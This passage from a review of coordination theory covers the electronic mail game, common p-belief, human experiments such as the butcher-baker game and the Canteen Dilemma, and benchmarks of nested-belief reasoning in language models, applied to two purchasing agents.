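Step 3 works only because the threshold is above 0.49. If the loss from ordering alone is 5 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 5/15, or one third. Suppose that B orders once it has received a message. A's expected gain from ordering while it waits for a reply is then 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 5, or about 2.3, so A orders. Since B can count on this, it is right to order when the first message arrives. If B hears nothing, it still holds off, because one sixth is below the threshold of one third. The factory gets both halves in 95% of the cases in which A is free. With a gain of 10 and this channel, nobody ever orders if the loss from ordering alone is above 9.5.

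The threshold also falls if the agents share their losses. Suppose that an order by one agent alone costs each of them 20, whichever agent places it. Holding off is then risky too, because the partner may order alone. B compares 10q − 20(1 − q) with −20q, and ordering is better once q exceeds two fifths. A's 0.49 is above that, so the induction fails at step 3, even though a lone order now costs the two agents more in total. Agents that share a budget can therefore coordinate with less certainty than agents with separate budgets.

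Morris and Shin identify another solution, in which the agents commit in advance. A developer could instruct A to order whenever it is free and B to order whenever the first message arrives, and tell both to ignore the confirmations. If both reliably obey, they order together in 95% of cases when A is free, even if each considers only its own budget. The plan fails if A may reconsider when no reply comes, because ordering is then too risky for A. Written instructions are a weaker commitment than the plan requires, since a language-model agent may not follow them.

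### How extra confirmations do harm

In the next case, an agent that orders alone again loses 20, but there are no confirmations. A sends one message if it is free, and B does not reply. A is 95% sure that B has the message. If B orders on receiving it, A can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 from ordering. B knows from the message that A is free, and expects A to order. Ordering is an equilibrium again, even though the channel is the same unreliable one over which the agents failed to coordinate before.

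A does worse when B sends confirmations, even though they give A more information. A confirmation arrives about 90% of the time and makes A certain that B has the message. But when none arrives, A's confidence that B has the message drops from 0.95 to 0.49, and A holds off. B knows this, so receiving A's message is no longer enough for B to act, because its confirmation may not have arrived.

Limiting the number of messages solves the problem, but the agents will sometimes fail to order together. If both know that the exchange stops after n messages, the sender of the last one expects no reply. The lack of a reply is therefore no evidence that the message was lost, and the sender can order with 95% confidence that it arrived. But all the earlier messages must have arrived too, so the probability that both agents order when A is free is at most 0.95ⁿ. This is 95% for one message, 90% for two,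 about 60% for ten, and zero with no limit.

In this example, the agents would do better with no channel. B would then know only that A is free four times in five, which is above the threshold of two thirds. If B always ordered, it would waste its money one time in five but still gain 4 on average.

Coordination can fail when agents rely on repeated confirmations. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that this failure persists under more realistic message timing and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. It may also persist when players choose whether to communicate. It therefore seems safer for a developer to fix in advance which message is the last than to let agents keep confirming until they are sure.

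### Common p-belief

In these examples, the depth of A and B's shared knowledge is a poor guide to whether they can order. They can order after a single message without confirmations, which gives them shared knowledge only to depth 1, but not after nineteen messages in the electronic mail game, which give them depth 19. If ordering alone costs 5, depth 1 is enough with or without confirmations. The depth that agents need therefore depends on the payoffs and the channel.

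*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a better measure of near-common knowledge, called common p-belief. An agent p-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Common 1-belief is essentially common knowledge.

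Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has a finite definition that replaces the endless list of nested beliefs. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines it using p-evident events. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

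A broadcast shows how to use this definition. Suppose that the manager decides whether A is free, and if so announces it on a channel that each agent hears with probability 0.95, independently of the other. The event to consider is that both agents hear the announcement. When this happens:

- Each agent knows that A is free, because it has heard the announcement.
- Each agent gives a probability of 0.95 to the other having heard it, and so gives the same probability to the event that both heard.

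The event is therefore 0.95-evident, and whenever it happens, it is common 0.95-belief that A is free. When the manager makes the announcement, the event happens with probability 0.95², or about 90%. Neither agent has to confirm anything or reason beyond the second point.

A and B have an equilibrium in which they order only if p is at least as high as the payoff threshold. In the broadcast, p is 0.95, well above the threshold of two thirds, and an agent that hears the announcement can expect 8.5 from ordering. The channel could lose up to a third of the messages and ordering would still be worthwhile. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion for a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate even though their shared knowledge goes no deeper than depth 1, provided that the failure rate is below a bound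 set by the payoffs.

In the electronic mail game, by contrast, Morris and Shin show that for any p of one half or more, it is never common p-belief that A is free, however many messages arrive. For p up to 0.49, it becomes common p-belief as soon as the first message arrives. The agents could therefore order when an agent that ordered alone lost 5 and the threshold was one third.

Another advantage of thresholds below one half is that the design of the channel matters much less. Let δ be the probability that the limit blocks A, and suppose the agents start from the same probabilities. Morris and Shin report a theorem that, for p below one half, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p) that the agents have common p-belief that A is free. This holds for any arrangement of messages, including endless confirmations. When the agents share their losses, the threshold is two fifths.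 If the limit blocks A one time in a hundred, the agents then have common 0.4-belief that A is free at least 97% of the time.

Common p-belief also gives an approximate version of Aumann's theorem on disagreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) states that if two agents start from the same probabilities and their updated estimates are common p-belief, those estimates differ by at most 1 − p. If A's and B's estimates of the chance of delivery were common 0.95-belief, they could differ by at most five percentage points.

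*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proposes a measure with two numbers, δ and ε, which are different from the δ and ε above. Here δ measures how far each agent is from being able to tell whether some event has happened, and ε measures how often the fact is false when the event happens. For the broadcast, δ is about 0.053, because an agent that has heard the announcement is occasionally wrong to conclude that both have, and ε is 0, because the manager announces only what is true. The measure separates two kinds of error that a single p combines, and it also applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as a price.

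### Where small errors still do harm

Automatic confirmations are artificial, but the same unravelling can start without any messages. Suppose that A is free to order only if the price is below 400 dollars, and that each agent has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the price. If B reads 399.99, A's reading is about as likely to be above 400 as below it, so B holds off. A then has the same doubt when its own reading is close to the highest one at which B would order, and this limit moves down step by step. Morris and Shin credit this kind of example to the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Kajii and Morris prove a related result for two people who each see a number, where the two numbers are always close together. Certain facts about the numbers are common knowledge whenever they are true if the numbers always match, but if the numbers can differ, then for any p above one half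 those facts are never common p-belief once the difference is small enough. A and B would do better to read the price from one shared record than to rely on two separate estimates, even excellent ones.

Uncertain timing causes similar trouble when agents pay for every minute they act alone. Suppose that A and B each rent a machine that is useful only while the other's is running, and that A's message telling B to start takes either no time or one minute, with equal probability. A plans to start one minute after the earliest time B could start, because until then there is only an even chance that B's machine is running. For the same reason, B plans to wait until it is sure that A has started. No pair of starting times satisfies both plans, so neither agent ever starts, although agents following fixed rules would waste at most a minute. This problem doesn't arise if the agents only need to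 act by certain deadlines. In one of the games that Gonczarowski and Moses describe, the second player attacks if a message that the prospects are good reaches her by her deadline.

High common p-belief may also fail when agents choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin describe two people who want to meet on a long street. They would rather meet at a bar at one end in dry weather and at a restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is right 95% of the time. Each person's choice of spot affects their own payoff only by changing the distance between them. Suppose the second person plans to stand 100 metres further along when the forecast is wet. The first allows for a wrong forecast and moves only 90 metres between dry and wet days. The second, making the same allowance, then moves only 81 metres, and the adjustments continue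 until both ignore the weather and always go to the same spot. This happens with any imperfect forecast, however accurate.

Agents that must match a price or a quantity exactly face a choice of this kind. If a developer restricts them to a short list of options, a high enough p is again sufficient. Morris and Shin report that in a game with finitely many choices, if each player would strictly lose by deviating from an equilibrium, there is some p below 1 for which that equilibrium survives when the payoffs are common p-belief.

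### Whether agents would reason this way

Rubinstein doubted that players would fail to coordinate after a long exchange of messages, but as *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) points out, he only speculated about how people would play. The induction assumes that each agent reasons through as many steps as there are messages and expects its partner to do the same. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) examines what happens when agents reason only to a limited depth.

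Suppose that the threshold is the original two thirds and that, in the orders of theory of mind defined earlier, an order-0 agent always tries to order. An order-1 A then orders whenever it is free, and an order-1 B orders after one message. An order-2 A expects B to need that message, so it waits for a confirmation. An order-3 B expects A to wait for the confirmation, so it waits for a second message. Each additional level of reasoning adds one message, and two order-k agents both order once k messages have arrived. Deeper reasoning therefore delays coordination, but it prevents coordination completely only if the reasoning is unlimited.

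Strzalecki proves that a single finite number of messages can be enough for every agent to coordinate, however deep its reasoning, if deep reasoners expect to meet enough shallow ones. The result holds even if a small proportion of agents reason without limit. It may not apply to agents with long experience of each other, since people in one experiment coordinated at first but stopped as they repeated the game. A strong current language model can certainly follow the induction when someone explains it, but that doesn't show it would apply the argument unprompted during a task such as buying a machine part.

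A different objection is that agents may settle on an equilibrium other than the one the theory picks out. Liang's (2022) proof for Rubinstein's original game, in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, assumes that the first player acts cautiously when the situation is unfavourable. Without that assumption, there is also an equilibrium in which both players always take the risky action. The machine-part version excludes this equilibrium, because A cannot order when the limit blocks it. But the favourable results also allow more than one equilibrium. Even when A's freedom to order is common 0.95-belief, never ordering remains an equilibrium, since an agent that expects its partner to hold off should hold off too. A high enough p makes a joint order possible, but the agents still need some reason to expect it of each other, such as an instruction or a convention.

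The calculations also assume that errors are independent. If an outage stops either every message or none, B can conclude from one arrival that its confirmation will arrive too, and the induction fails at step 4. Two copies of one language model may also have correlated errors, because they are likely to misread an ambiguous message in the same way. This makes each copy better at predicting the other without making either more likely to be right. If both read "blocked" as "free", each correctly expects the other to try to order, but the purchasing system rejects A's order and B is left with a useless half. A confirmation from a copy is also weaker evidence that a message was clear, since the copy may have made the same mistake as the sender.

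Being copies does not by itself exempt A and B from the induction, because they may reason identically but they have different information. When A has received no reply, it has to allow for the possibility that B received no message, in which case B would still hold off.

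## Experiments with people on shared and common knowledge

People coordinate all the time, although nobody can think through an endless list of nested beliefs. Experiments on how people do this are relevant to language-model agents because they show which shortcuts a finite mind can use and where those shortcuts fail. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same shortcuts and mistakes. This is only a reason to look for them, since a model trained on text about a mistake may not make it.

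### Butchers and bakers

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, paired people in an online game as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns, which earned more if the butcher made hot dogs that day. The butcher had a matching choice, and hot dogs were worth making only when their price was high. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, and varied how the players heard about a good price. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the conditions from the baker's side:

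| Condition | How the news travels | What the baker knows about the butcher |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | A messenger tells the baker the price. | Nothing. The butcher may not have heard. |
| Shared knowledge | The messenger tells both, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker has heard. | The butcher knows the price. |
| Shared knowledge, one level deeper | The messenger also tells the butcher that the baker will hear the price, but not that the baker will learn of the butcher's visit. | The butcher knows the price, and knows that the baker knows it. |
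| Common knowledge | A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone. | Every level holds. |

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), lead author Kyle Thomas said that about 15% of people attempted joint work with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half, and about 90%.

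People who attempted joint work with shared knowledge were often unlikely to find a partner. In the second row of the table, the baker knows that the butcher has heard the price, but the butcher has only private knowledge, and just 10 to 15% of people with private knowledge attempted joint work. In the third row, the butcher has the knowledge that the baker had in the second row, so the baker has roughly an even chance of finding a partner. A careful baker would therefore treat the two conditions very differently. But *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* notes in its review of such experiments that people have difficulty telling one order of shared knowledge from another.

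Payoffs also seem to have mattered less than theory predicts. If people compared the chance of finding a partner with a payoff threshold, more of them would attempt joint work when it paid better. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that with private knowledge the rate of attempts stayed at about 15% even when the researchers changed the payouts or the number of people involved. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the mind treats common knowledge as a distinct category, which people take as permission to coordinate. That fits the large jump in attempts in the loudspeaker condition better than a gradual calculation of risk does.

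### When the message is advice

In at least one experiment, common knowledge did not do best. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You better play 7*, had pairs of players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without seeing the other's choice. The payoff was:

```
payoff = 6 + lower number − (own number − lower number)
```

If both choose 7, each gets 13, and if both choose 1, each gets 7. A player who chooses 7 when the partner chooses 1 gets only 1. A player who expects the partner to choose either 7 or 1 should therefore choose 7 if 7 seems more likely. In earlier experiments, pairs could reach the best outcome if they stayed together, but players who changed partners every round never settled on it.

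In experiments by Devetag and colleagues, players changed partners at random over thirteen rounds. After a short learning phase, some of them received advice to choose 7. In the weakest version, described in the 2012 working paper, the advice appeared on every player's screen each round, but it was not common knowledge that everyone saw it. Even this advice made players choose 7, and pairs coordinate on 7, more often than no advice did. Under some conditions, pairs coordinated more often when the advice was shared knowledge to depth 2 than when it was common knowledge, the opposite of what Devetag and colleagues had predicted.

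The two games pose different problems, which may explain part of the contrast. A baker with private knowledge doubts whether the butcher knows that hot dogs would pay. In the number game, the payoffs do not change from day to day, but a player lacks a reason to expect a stranger to choose 7. Advice that makes 7 stand out can provide some reason, even if each player sees it alone. This doesn't explain why depth 2 would ever beat common knowledge, and that result needs replication before anyone builds on it. But other researchers have also seen people coordinate without common knowledge. In a laboratory experiment designed to remove it, Külpmann and Khantadze (2016, *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*) found that about 76% of people still chose the action that leads to the best joint outcome.

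### The Canteen Dilemma

The market game researchers told players how much their partners knew. In ordinary life, people usually have to work this out themselves. Thomas Bolander, Robin Engelhardt and Thomas Nicolet designed a game to test whether they can. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* reports results from 802 participants, 680 of them online workers and 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark.

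Two colleagues arrive at work by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time and must go either to the canteen or to her office. They want to have coffee together in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. They cannot communicate. After choosing, each rates how certain she is that the other made the same choice.

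The online players started with a bonus of $10 and lost part of it in each of up to ten rounds. If both declared the highest certainty, meeting in the canteen cost each player 1 cent and going to their offices cost each 2 cents. Splitting up, or going to the canteen at 9:00 or later, could cost as much as $9.21. The game ended early if either player ran out of money.

Suppose that the players want to be sure of never splitting up:

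1. A player who arrives at 9:00 or 9:10 has to go to her office.
2. A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and goes to her office. To be sure of matching her, the player has to go to the office too.
3. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and, by step 2, goes to her office. So the player at 8:40 goes to the office as well.
4. The same argument applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10.

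The only safe strategy is therefore to go to the office every time. Two players who do this with full certainty lose 20 cents over ten rounds and keep $9.80, which is the most that any strategy can guarantee. The argument is much the same as the one for the electronic mail game, with earlier arrival times in place of additional messages.

An early cut-off does not prevent the players from splitting up. Suppose that both go to the canteen if they arrive before 8:30 and to the office otherwise. They will split up whenever one arrives at 8:20 and the other at 8:30, and any other cut-off causes the same problem at a different time. If all combinations of arrival times are equally likely, the players split up in one round out of six wherever they put the cut-off, so an earlier one only means that they have coffee less often. Over ten rounds, two players with the same cut-off would have about a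 16% chance of never splitting up.

The online players kept an average bonus of $2.36. Only 46 of their 340 pairs, or 14%, finished all ten rounds with money left. The students played up to thirty rounds for imaginary money and did somewhat better, but 18% of one class and 31% of the other still lost everything.

Players switched from the canteen to the office at about 8:50, which is also where their knowledge changes:

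| Arrival | What the player knows about "we both arrived before 9:00" | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | It is false. | The vast majority went to the office. |
| 8:50 | It may be false, because the colleague may have arrived at 9:00. | About half went to the canteen. |
| 8:40 | It is true, but the colleague may not know this. | About 90% went to the canteen. |
| 8:30 | It is true and both know it, but the colleague may not know that both know it. | Most went to the canteen, with high confidence. |
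| 8:10 | It is shared knowledge to depth 3, but possibly no deeper. | Most went to the canteen, with high confidence. |

(The paper counts one level more, because it starts from what each player knows about her own arrival.) Players' confidence fell slightly between 8:10 and 8:40, so depth had some effect on them, but it barely changed what they did. Experience didn't help much either. The share who went to the canteen stayed near 90% among players arriving at 8:40 and near half among those arriving at 8:50 across rounds. Online players became a little more cautious after a costly round, but this only moved later failures to earlier arrival times.

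The players may have made these choices because they doubted that their partners understood the argument for the safe strategy, even if they understood it themselves. A player who arrives at 8:40 has a colleague who arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. If the colleague nearly always goes to the canteen at 8:30 and does so half the time at 8:50, the chance of meeting her there is about three quarters. A player who had worked out the safe strategy would lose money by following it alone, because going to the office while a colleague goes to the canteen costs just as much as the reverse.

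The players' answers after the game make this explanation less likely. Bolander and colleagues asked what time would have been safe for the canteen if the two players could have agreed on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and under 4% gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. Doubts about the partner should not affect this answer, because the players were asked to suppose that they could agree. The researchers also asked whether, for a player who arrives at 8:10, it is common knowledge that both arrived before 9:00, and 89% said yes. This is weaker evidence, since in everyday speech "common knowledge" can mean something that everyone knows.

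The researchers later repeated the game with twelve students and a pack of cards, to check whether a liking for coffee had affected the results. Two players each received a card from 2 to 10, always one apart, and secretly chose a white stone worth $2 or a black one worth $1. White was valid only if both numbers were below 9, and players who chose different colours lost everything they had won. The researchers read the rules aloud to the whole class, so everyone knew that the others had heard them. With an 8, the equivalent of arriving at 8:50, students chose white only about 20% of the time, perhaps because the penalty was obvious. But no one chose black with a 5 or lower, and in interviews only one student doubted from the start that a safe cut-off existed.

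This seems to contradict the market game and *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, a 2019 review that stresses how sensitive people are to different kinds of knowledge. To reconcile them, Bolander and colleagues suggest that people may use the distinction well when an experimenter or a loudspeaker makes it plain, yet fail to notice which situation they are in when they have to work it out. Language-model agents would often have to work it out, because their instructions rarely list what each partner knows about the others.

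No one appears to have published a version of the Canteen Dilemma with language models as players. The closest test is in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), where one model plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. They win if they choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. In one version, each knows who the other is, and "stitches" suits them both. In another, the surgeon knows only that her partner knows she is a surgeon. "Scalpel" is then a natural choice for her, and a tailor who considers what the surgeon doesn't know should probably choose it too. This tests whether a model adjusts to one-sided knowledge, but it has no chain of cases like the arrival times in the Canteen Dilemma, so it cannot show whether a model mistakes a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge.

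### Limited recursion and a sense of publicness

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, offer a possible explanation for both the successes and the failures. They propose that people combine two abilities. One is recursion, the ability to follow thoughts such as "she knows that I know", which becomes difficult after two or three levels. The other is an intuitive sense that an event is public. Someone who sees an event in the open, with other people visibly watching, registers that it is "out there" without building up the levels one at a time, and can infer any particular level if she needs it.

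This mental shortcut resembles the finite definition of common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact and knows that it is common knowledge. The shortcut depends on the event being public, not just striking. If each resident of a building peers through a gap in the curtains at a vandal in the courtyard, all of them have seen a striking event, but none has reason to think that the others know about it.

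The account predicts that people will lose track of nested beliefs when there are too many levels, and that they will sometimes mistake a few levels, or none, for common knowledge. The second error extends the curse of knowledge to other people's minds, since the person making it assumes that the other characters know what one character knows.

To test these predictions, De Freitas and colleagues had 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of their shared garden. In the public version, they are watering the garden together when it happens. In the asymmetrical version, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who also tells her that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then tells Edward about that conversation. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how certain they were that Edward was having various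 thoughts, from "A car crash just happened" to thoughts with two, four and six levels of nesting.

When the event was public, average certainty was 87.7% for the crash itself, 76.2% for two levels, 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. Most of the drop came between the crash itself and two levels, and certainty fell by less than four percentage points from two levels to six. In the other versions, participants rated deeply nested thoughts as much less likely, but still more likely than the stories justified.

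The researchers also tried a sentence with eighteen levels, which nobody could be expected to follow. Three fictional commentators all said it was hard to think about. The first believed that Edward and Sally would both know it however many levels it had, the second believed that they would not, and the third believed that there was no way to tell. When the event was public, 63.3% of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version.

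A second study used animated films of two security guards in a library, because people might find the sentences difficult even if they understood the situation. Fifty-seven people watched films in which a student spilled coffee. When the guards saw the spill and each other in the open, 89.5% of participants agreed that the guards had arbitrarily deep knowledge of it. When each guard saw the spill from behind bookshelves without seeing the other, 17.5% agreed, although neither guard had any reason to think that the other knew. Participants gave nested beliefs in this private version average certainty ratings of between 30.2% and 35.5%.

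Some of that excess may come from people's reluctance to use the bottom of a rating scale. But this cannot explain the 17.5%, because those participants were choosing between commentators. The error is easy to make. De Freitas and Pinker admit that while designing the second study, they assumed one-sided information justified two levels of nested belief, until Huang noticed the mistake.

The evidence is stronger for the average participant than for individuals. In the first study, an ideal reasoner's answers, combined with a steady decline with difficulty, accounted for 90.5% of the variation between average ratings but only about 30% of the variation between individual participants. Both studies were small.

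### Whether nested beliefs do the work

Participants in these studies judged what fictional characters believed and did not have to coordinate with anyone. A public event might lead people to act together without thinking about what others believe. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. The moon is a public signal, but corals have no nested beliefs about it.

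Two experiments described by the Association for Psychological Science suggest that people respond to what others know, at least when the difference in knowledge is plain. In one, participants sang Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in front of judges on a video screen. They were more embarrassed when they believed the judges knew the singer could see them than when they believed the judges did not know. The video was a recording, but both groups believed the judges were watching them, so that belief alone cannot explain the difference. In the other experiment, participants read about a man who invites a colleague home, either openly or by hinting. When he hinted, participants became less certain about what each character believed with each added level of nesting, but they remained certain at all levels when he asked openly. Neither experiment measured coordination.

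In the market game, a public event makes joint work much more likely but does not guarantee it. If 85% of players attempt joint work after a loudspeaker announcement, and they decide independently, both members of a pair will do so about 72% of the time. In the first shared-knowledge condition, where about half of the better-informed players and about 15% of their partners try, the figure is between 7 and 8%. The gap between the two conditions is therefore much larger for pairs than for individuals.

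Shallow shared knowledge has a more mixed record. In the Canteen Dilemma, pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 86% of the time, although they never had common knowledge that they were early enough. When one of them arrived at 8:50, nearly half the pairs split up. So treating a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge usually worked, and failed mainly when one player could not be sure that both were early enough. This may be why people keep doing it. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the inference is often sensible, as when a child learns a word from one adult and assumes that other speakers will understand it. Mistakes also tend to be less serious in everyday life than in the game, where one could mean losing $9.21 out of $10.

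*The Paradox of Social Interaction* raises a more fundamental problem, which is that if each person tries to predict the other by working out what the other predicts, neither has anywhere to start. Theories that look only for a consistent set of beliefs avoid this circle, but do not explain how people choose between several consistent sets. The alternative is that people reason as a group, or ask what they would agree to do if they could talk, an idea called virtual bargaining. This would help explain why private advice to choose 7 was useful, since two players who could talk would surely agree on 7. Virtual bargaining is less effective as a remedy for the Canteen Dilemma. Most participants said they would have agreed on a cut-off, but any cut-off leaves the two colleagues in different places one morning in six.

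## Tests of nested-belief reasoning in language models

Players in the Canteen Dilemma had to infer what a colleague knew and then act on it. In most tests of language models, the model only has to read a story in which the characters see different things and answer a question about what one of them believes.

### How a story test works

These tests are based on the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists devised for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Adding characters allows questions with more levels of nested belief. For example, Ann, Bob and Carol are in a kitchen and all see that the key is in the drawer. Carol leaves, and Bob moves the key to a box while Ann watches. Then Bob leaves, and Ann moves the key to a bag. The usual rules are that people see everything that happens in the room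 they are in, that everyone knows who is in the room, and that beliefs last until new evidence changes them.

| Order | Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the key? | Bag | Ann's move |
| 1 | Where does Ann think the key is? | Bag | Ann's move |
| 2 | Where does Ann think Bob thinks the key is? | Box | Bob's move, the last one that Ann saw Bob see |
| 3 | Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks the key is? | Drawer | The opening scene, the last time all three saw the key together |

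A question's order is the number of beliefs nested in it. This matches the orders of theory of mind defined earlier, since a model answering a first-order question is reasoning about one other mind. A model's benchmark score at each order is the share of questions it answers correctly.

### From early doubts to perfect scores

As Ackerman recounts, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks and argued that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Tomer Ullman disputed this, showing that performance collapsed after small changes to the stories that would not confuse a person.

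Early results on deeper questions also conflicted. *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced a benchmark of Sally-Anne-like stories with questions up to fourth order, and concluded that claims of genuine theory of mind were questionable, especially at higher orders. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) found GPT-4 at human level and Google's Flan-PaLM close to it on orders 2 to 6. However, that paper counts the reader's own thought as a level, and its sixth-order statements contain only three or four nested beliefs by the count used here.

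By June 2026, one method had made the Hi-ToM benchmark look solved. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, propose RecToM, which builds each character's view of events inside the view of the character before. For the third-order question about the key, it works as follows:

1. The language model turns the story into a list of events, and a program works out the state of the kitchen after each.
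2. The method builds Ann's version of events. It keeps what she could observe and fills any gaps with what she last believed.
3. It builds Bob's version from Ann's version, not from the original story. Here Bob last saw the key in the box.
4. It builds Carol's version from that one. The key is still in the drawer, so the nested question has become "Where is the key?"

On 400 Hi-ToM questions with 15 answer options each, GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with step-by-step reasoning alone, and only 60% on the second-order questions. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B both scored 100%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5%, and the smaller Gemma 4 scored 99.5%. GPT-5.4 used about eleven times as much text per question with RecToM as with step-by-step reasoning alone.

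RecToM scored slightly lower on FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, with results from 86.1% to 97.5%. One typical error was to assume that someone who arrived for the end of a conversation had heard all of it. Similarly, if a developer adds an agent to a shared channel halfway through a job, the other agents will probably assume it has seen the earlier messages. RecToM also needs rules about who can observe what. The benchmarks supply these rules, but a purchasing agent would usually have to guess them.

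### How many levels a question really tests

Suppose that nobody had left the kitchen and all three had watched the key go into the bag. The third-order question would be worded the same, but a model could answer it from that one event without tracking each person's beliefs separately. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this happens constantly in existing benchmarks.

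A question's effective order is the number of different events that settle its successive parts ("Ann thinks", "Ann thinks Bob thinks", and so on). The original kitchen question has an effective order of three, and the version in which nobody leaves has an effective order of one. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, only three have an effective order of four, and the average is 2.07. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. A perfect score on Hi-ToM is therefore mostly evidence that a model can track two levels of belief.

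A full effective order does not rule out every shortcut. In the kitchen story, Carol herself also thinks the key is in the drawer, so a model could ignore what Ann and Bob think and still answer correctly. This shortcut fails if Carol looks back through the window while Bob puts the key in the box, and Ann and Bob each notice her but don't notice that the other has. Carol now thinks the key is in the box, and Ann and Bob each know that she does. But Ann still thinks that Bob thinks that Carol thinks it is in the drawer, and no shorter chain of beliefs leads to that answer.

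You and colleagues built a new benchmark, HopToM, with 1,000 questions of full effective order and 800 controls that allow shortcuts. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 44.6% at second and 20.0% at fourth. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. More reasoning helped a good deal:

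| How the models answered | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| With extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| With HopTrace, no extended thinking | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| With HopTrace and extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

In HopTrace, the researchers' own method, the model reads the story once and writes down who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then answers the questions. RecToM averaged 45.0% at fourth order on the new questions, far below its scores on Hi-ToM.

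You and colleagues examined two open models more closely and found that 75% and 50% of their fourth-order errors were correct answers to a shallower question. They then hid one paragraph of the story at a time. For most of these errors, the paragraph that mattered most was the one that settled the shallower question. For A and B, this would mean confusing "A thinks B knows the limit" with "A knows the limit", which is the curse of knowledge.

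Twenty people answered questions on three of the stories and got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right. They could not reread the text, so comparing them with the models is unfair to them.

### Keeping track of who saw what

The strongest models seem to have most of their difficulty in recording who saw what, rather than in reasoning about beliefs. When You et al. gave their program correct records for 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when it used records that models had written. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program when they applied its rules themselves.

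Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with an older model, GPT-4o, in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. GPT-4o scored 61.4% on a benchmark about people's beliefs and goals in a household. When a program tracked the state of the house for it, it scored 88.3%, compared with 82.5% for humans. Some trouble with beliefs remained. The researchers inspected 40 remaining errors from this benchmark and another, and in 27 of them the record of events was correct.

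### Noticing one's own ignorance

In a story test, the model reads the whole story, whereas an agent is one of the characters and may have missed something. Ackerman's container game, described earlier, includes a task that puts the model in the agent's position. The player leaves the room while others stay behind, and must then name the contents of a container. Somebody may have changed the contents in the meantime, so the player should give up half a point to ask the teammate, who knows what they are. In the matching scenarios, the player saw the last change and should pass.

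When models had to choose immediately, none did notably better than chance on this task, and newer models did no better than older ones. Yet the newest models matched people at judging what a teammate knew. Two control experiments help explain the difference. In one, Ackerman asked six models plain questions about who knew what. They were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate but only 61.5% of the time about themselves. In the other, he replaced the story with an explicit list of what each player knew, and average accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. The models had therefore understood the rules and could pick the right move, but had failed to represent the possibility that the world had changed without their knowledge.

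Written reasoning largely removes the deficit in the best recent models, some of which then do as well as people. The way a model refers to itself seems to matter, since success was more common when its reasoning used "I" than when it used "you". This held only up to a point, because very frequent use of "I" tended to come from insistent claims to know things. The ten human players came from online groups interested in AI alignment, so their scores show little more than that the task is feasible.

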